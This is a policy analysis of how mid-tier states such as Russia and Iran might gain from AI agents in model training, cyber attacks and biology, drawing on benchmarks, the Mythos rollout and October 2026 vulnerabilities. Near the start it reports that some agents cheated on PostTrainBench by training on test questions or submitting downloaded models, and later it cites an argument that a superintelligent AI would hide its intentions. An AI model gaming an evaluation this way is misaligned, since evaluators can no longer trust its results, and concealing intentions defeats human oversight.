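*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training by themselves. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 to improve a small pre-trained model's score on a particular test, with no starting code. Averaged over seven tests and four models, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions released by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. The best open-weight agent, GLM-5, reached only 13.9%, which matters for states that cannot rely on access to closed models.

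The agents did better on narrow tasks. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had to make its model good at many things, while the agent could concentrate on one. A state that wants a single skill may have a similar advantage.

Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded. A state without experienced engineers might not notice this cheating.

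These results are from March 2026, and agents have been improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9%, and stronger open-weight models than GLM-5 have come out since the test. Engineers can also write down some of their experience for agents to use, which makes it as easy to copy as a model. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes a set of reusable instructions and tools for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. Agents that used the set consistently did better on the same benchmark.

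Agents are weaker at deciding what to investigate. In the test mentioned earlier, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets, abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half the budget unspent. Researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, but two papers are a small sample, and knowing that an AI had written them could have made the researchers harsher. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

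This weakness matters less for a state that wants to catch up than for a leader. The leaders have already found which directions work, so the follower mainly needs the engineering that agents do well. Agents could therefore shorten the delay caused by a lack of know-how, especially in adapting downloaded models. There is much less evidence that they could manage a large pre-training run. Rank and colleagues gave each agent a single chip, and neither experiment tested whether an agent could keep thousands of chips working together for months.

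Nor have open recipes been enough so far, to judge by how little Sberbank seems to have saved by following DeepSeek's published design.

### Battlefield data

The war in Ukraine has given the Russian army unique data sets that could improve its military systems, according to Charter97's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Huxiu reports that Russia is using AI to help drones find targets and to recognise objects in satellite images. Thousands of aerial pictures of camouflaged vehicles may improve such systems more than a larger computing cluster would.

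The same pictures would do little to improve a general model, which learns to write programs or answer questions about biology mainly from text. They could give Russia better drones without bringing it much closer to a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Drone work may even draw staff away from general models, since Bloomberg reports that the arms industry has absorbed many of the country's specialists.

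Records of Russia's past cyber attacks might be more useful. Engineers could turn them into realistic environments in which a model would learn to carry out a long series of commands. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is particularly weak at this kind of task. But the intelligence services would have to share some of their most secret files with the engineers.

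## Whether a capability stays dangerous after the leaders have moved on

A mid-tier state usually gets a dangerous capability some time after the leading developers do. How much harm the state can still do with it depends largely on what defenders did in the meantime, and defenders can do more to protect software than to protect people from a pathogen.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. Like Heim and Pilz's critical period, it gives people time to prepare for capabilities they know attackers will soon have. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that restricting what models can do is not enough and society also has to get better at coping with them.

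Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that misuse could be catastrophic. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so she expects permanent restrictions to become both more invasive and less effective. She imagines that a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

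Toner would rather delay the spread for a limited time and use the delay well. For cyber, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure to rework their security, putting the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery from large attacks. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing treatments that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. (She is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.)

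Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, because preparation can start before the capability exists. The buffer shrinks when a capability arrives earlier than expected. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A government that had planned its defences around the trend would have had about seven months less to prepare.

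Some people have told Toner that the lead itself protects defenders, since they can always use a newer model than the attacker has. She thinks this works to some extent in some cases. But someone still has to use the newer model to protect every system that needs it.

How much protection a buffer gives depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose a company publishes a fix one month after a leading model finds a flaw, and the number of exposed machines then halves every two months. If attackers get an equally good model after five months, a quarter of the machines are still exposed. If attackers have to wait two years, only about one in 3,000 is. Some owners never install fixes, so the second figure is too low, but the example still suggests why open-weight models matter so much for defence. Defenders would have the longer buffer if states had to train their own models, but AISI estimates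 that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber.

The buffer can also be shorter than that lag. At least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. A state could look for such techniques itself. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, an interview with Saxe, covers how governments could turn GLM and Kimi models into cyber weapons through further training.

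### Five months of Project Glasswing

The months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 are the best test of the argument so far. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. The project's 11 founding partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Just Security reports that 40 more organisations received access. Participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In September, Fasano and colleagues published their tests of GLM-5.3 and judged that the defenders' head start was over because comparable models "have now arrived".

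Public records also show that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Epoch AI doubts that a better model explains all of the increase, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. If so, both defenders and attackers could have started finding them before April.

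Mythos Preview was much less useful to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in code they had reportedly already checked with several other AI tools. This is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that a small, heavily checked program can have few flaws left for a model to find.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, is far from that point. In mid-October, OpenAI searched it with an unreleased model built for cyber work. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the search produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million. Each lets an attacker who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. Six months after Glasswing began, the kernel, one of the world's most closely examined programs, still contained hundreds of serious flaws that a strong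 model could find in ten days.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

During those ten days, other contributors fixed more than 100 similar flaws in the kernel. If each of OpenAI's exploits uses a different flaw, fixing them all at that rate would take about three months, and owners would then have to install the fixes. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) concludes that Mythos and its successors have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

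Even a simple fix can take weeks to reach users. Anthropic reported a Linux flaw that lets an attacker take over some servers remotely without logging in. The kernel's developers published a fix that changes four lines of code in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October. About 2.1 million servers accept the kind of connection that Anthropic's exploit uses. Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation by 6 November, possibly because the flaw is harder to exploit than its severity rating implies.

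Small organisations are likely to be the slowest to repair their systems. In June the Trump administration ordered a 30-day government review before developers share new frontier models with trusted partners. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports that Amy Robertson of MITRE, a defence contractor, said on a panel that 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to build defences against them. Another speaker pointed out that scanning is only the first step. An organisation then has to confirm what it found, decide what to fix first and install the repairs, and many, such as small rural telephone companies, lack the staff.

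A fix can even help attackers, because it reveals what was wrong. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before they reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. Anyone who visited the attacker's web page would have exposed files on their computer without clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute and took less than two days.

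The researchers had first spent over $100,000 on preparation and preliminary tests, so a newcomer could not have done it for $1,000. But even the full amount is a small sum for a government, and the preparation can be reused. Firefox now releases a new version every week, so attacking each one for a year would cost another $52,000 if the method kept working.

The method may not keep working. Attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute, though Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

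### Black October

Between 16 and 23 October 2026, five serious security problems became public, and security specialists began to call the month "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reviews what happened next:

| Affected product | Problem | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, which runs many websites | two flaws that can give control of a server | widespread attempts, 24 firewalls taken over |
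| Brotli, Google's data compression software | a memory flaw | listed by the American government as exploited, few public details |
| Plex Media Server | a chain of four flaws | confirmed, mainly to install unwanted software |
| GitLab, used to store and manage code | a flaw with the highest severity score | none reported for this flaw |
| eMudhra, which certifies websites | eight compromised keys | no malicious use confirmed |

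The PHP case began with defenders doing what the adaptation-buffer argument recommends. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but could not make it work. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how two security groups, Calif and Google's Wiz, managed it with AI and warned the PHP Foundation. Details leaked before the fix was ready. Volunteers had to do much of the repair work under pressure, and the first fix left out older versions of PHP.

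Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the official announcement. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, according to Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*.

Far fewer attacks succeeded. An exploit for these flaws has to be adjusted for each target because memory layout varies between servers. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt an exploit to a new target in hours, but the open models it tested could not. An attacker limited to those open models would still have needed a human expert, so restricting access to frontier models gave defenders some protection even in October. Hacktron expects the gap between frontier and open models to shrink.

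Plex released its fix in early August, more than two months before the US government listed the flaws as exploited. The buffer gave Plex enough time to write the fix but not enough to get everyone to install it.

Reports of serious incidents continued into the following weeks. *Mechanized Malevolence*, on the opinion blog gaberocks, mentions hacks of blood banks and supermarket freezers, and disruption at large American banks. It does not establish who was responsible or whether AI played a part.

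### Whether an open Mythos would have been tolerable

Shortly before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that this would have sped up an existing problem rather than created a new kind of danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which was about as capable as Mythos, had been available for anyone to download for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

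In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this claim but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and that some people who had warned of a new era of instability deserved more credit. He still thinks people are good at muddling through. He also stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker still has to get victims to visit the web page.

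The calm after GLM-5.3's release in August is weak evidence of what an open release of Mythos would have done in April, because Glasswing's participants had months in between to repair their software. If those repairs prevented many attacks, an open Mythos in April would have done considerably more harm than GLM-5.3 did in August. If most of the flaws remained, as the slow pace of fixing suggests, those months made less difference and Lambert's comparison is fairer. It is unclear which is true, because nobody has published figures on how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities owners had fixed by August.

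Other estimates vary widely. *Monday AI Radar 21* includes a forecast that an open-weight Mythos would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. In a later post, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he gave about even odds that people had exaggerated those capabilities.

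Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but argues that society doesn't need to act in advance because it can respond as the damage appears. The essay argues that a superintelligent AI would be different because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike.

Hostile states fall between the two. Criminals often reveal an attack when they use stolen access to make money, but a military unit can break into a power company and stay hidden until a war. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, says that the first to use AI in this field gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. Whoever moves first can repair its own systems or place hidden exploits in an opponent's. Repairing the original flaw doesn't remove an intruder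 who is already inside, so a state that uses an open-weight model in the few months before its targets install their fixes may benefit for years. An autumn without visible attacks would not prove that it had failed to get in.

According to the ChinaTalk interview, AI has so far favoured defenders, who use it to remove software flaws in bulk and monitor their networks. This advantage seems most likely to last for companies like Google, which can repair and update their own software within days, and least likely to last for equipment that its owners can't easily update or replace. Such equipment includes much of the infrastructure that a hostile state would want to attack. Lawfare argues that governments should concentrate on securing these systems, because it considers keeping dangerous models from attackers "an unwinnable battle".

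### Why biology is different

A company can copy a software fix to millions of machines in a day, but if an attacker uses an old model to help make a pathogen, a newer model can at best speed up parts of the response. Suppose a vaccine takes one month to design and eight months to test, manufacture and distribute. A model that designs it in a day reduces the total from nine months to about eight. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An outbreak that doubles every ten days grows about 60-fold in two months, so saving even a little time early on helps, but it doesn't undo infections that have already happened.

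Most of the benefit of a lead in biology therefore has to come before an attack. Many of the measures Toner lists would work whichever model the attacker had used, and stocks of masks require no AI. But some would work less well against a government. Screening DNA orders can stop a terrorist who has to buy from a commercial supplier, but a state can make its own DNA, so monitoring for outbreaks, protective equipment and broadly effective treatments matter more against a state.

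Toner thought in 2025 that this buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known pathogens. Past experience gives little reason to expect governments to use the buffer. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report, from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, that warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, or up to about $16 billion a year worldwide. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations made by at least 11 high-level panels since the 2009 flu pandemic. Even after Covid-19, they provided only a fraction of the money needed.

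It is less clear how much current models help someone make a pathogen in the first place. In a randomised trial by Hong and co-authors, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the tasks, compared with about five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI nearly doubling the success rate or lowering it. They do suggest that a chatbot of that period could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. No comparable trial has tested the stronger models of 2026.

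Some specialised biological models, like AlphaFold, need so little compute that every state has enough. If a dangerous model of this size is possible, a university or a government laboratory might build it before any leading AI company does. There would then be no early warning from a frontier model, and the buffer might never begin. However, a model that needs little compute can still be hard to build. AlphaFold relied on a large public collection of known protein structures, and there may be no equally good data on the properties that make a pathogen dangerous.

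### What states gain over their existing programmes

How much a model matters to a state depends on what it adds to the hackers and scientists the state already employs. Russia had skilled military hackers long before language models could write code, and Iran also has experienced cyber units. According to Saxe, no single task holds back most attackers, but private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. A unit could then run more operations with the same staff. Suppose it has 100 hackers and each operation occupies ten of them for a year. If agents take over three-quarters of the work, the unit can run 40 operations a year instead of ten. It may gain much less against a single important ministry, because its best people would have worked on that target anyway.

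Cheaper exploits save a government little money. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,279 per exploit, while the hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one, so a state that needed ten would save less than $200,000. A large supply matters more because it lets the state use exploits more freely. Hackers often hold back a rare exploit, since defenders will repair the flaw once they notice an attack, but a unit with a hundred spares can risk losing some.

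Iran probably gains proportionally more than Russia from agents that can do experts' work, because it has fewer experts. But experts also make a model more useful. A Russian specialist could adapt the PHP exploit where an open model failed, then leave the repetitive work to agents. Specialists and agents together might be considerably more dangerous than either alone.

There is little public evidence that either country has gained much so far. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft accused Storm-0940, described only as a Chinese group, of using AI to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. Hackers also used AI agents against 16 South Korean banks and investment companies. The campaign that took over the 24 firewalls hit two belonging to an organisation affiliated with the American government. Researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's servers but no direct evidence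 that AI had written the exploit. Some of the scanning for the Linux flaw came through Russian VPN services, but these hide a user's location and can be used from outside Russia.

For biological weapons, the trial with novices is even weaker evidence about states. The Soviet Union produced anthrax and smallpox weapons decades before language models existed, and a government with trained biologists doesn't need a chatbot to explain basic techniques. A model might help it solve unusual problems, or let a smaller team do the same work, which would make a secret programme easier to hide. Iran might benefit more from such help than Russia, which inherited much of the Soviet expertise.

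Lack of capability is also only part of what has kept states from using such weapons. A contagious pathogen could spread back to the country that released it, and other states could retaliate against that country's territory. A terrorist group may not care about either risk.
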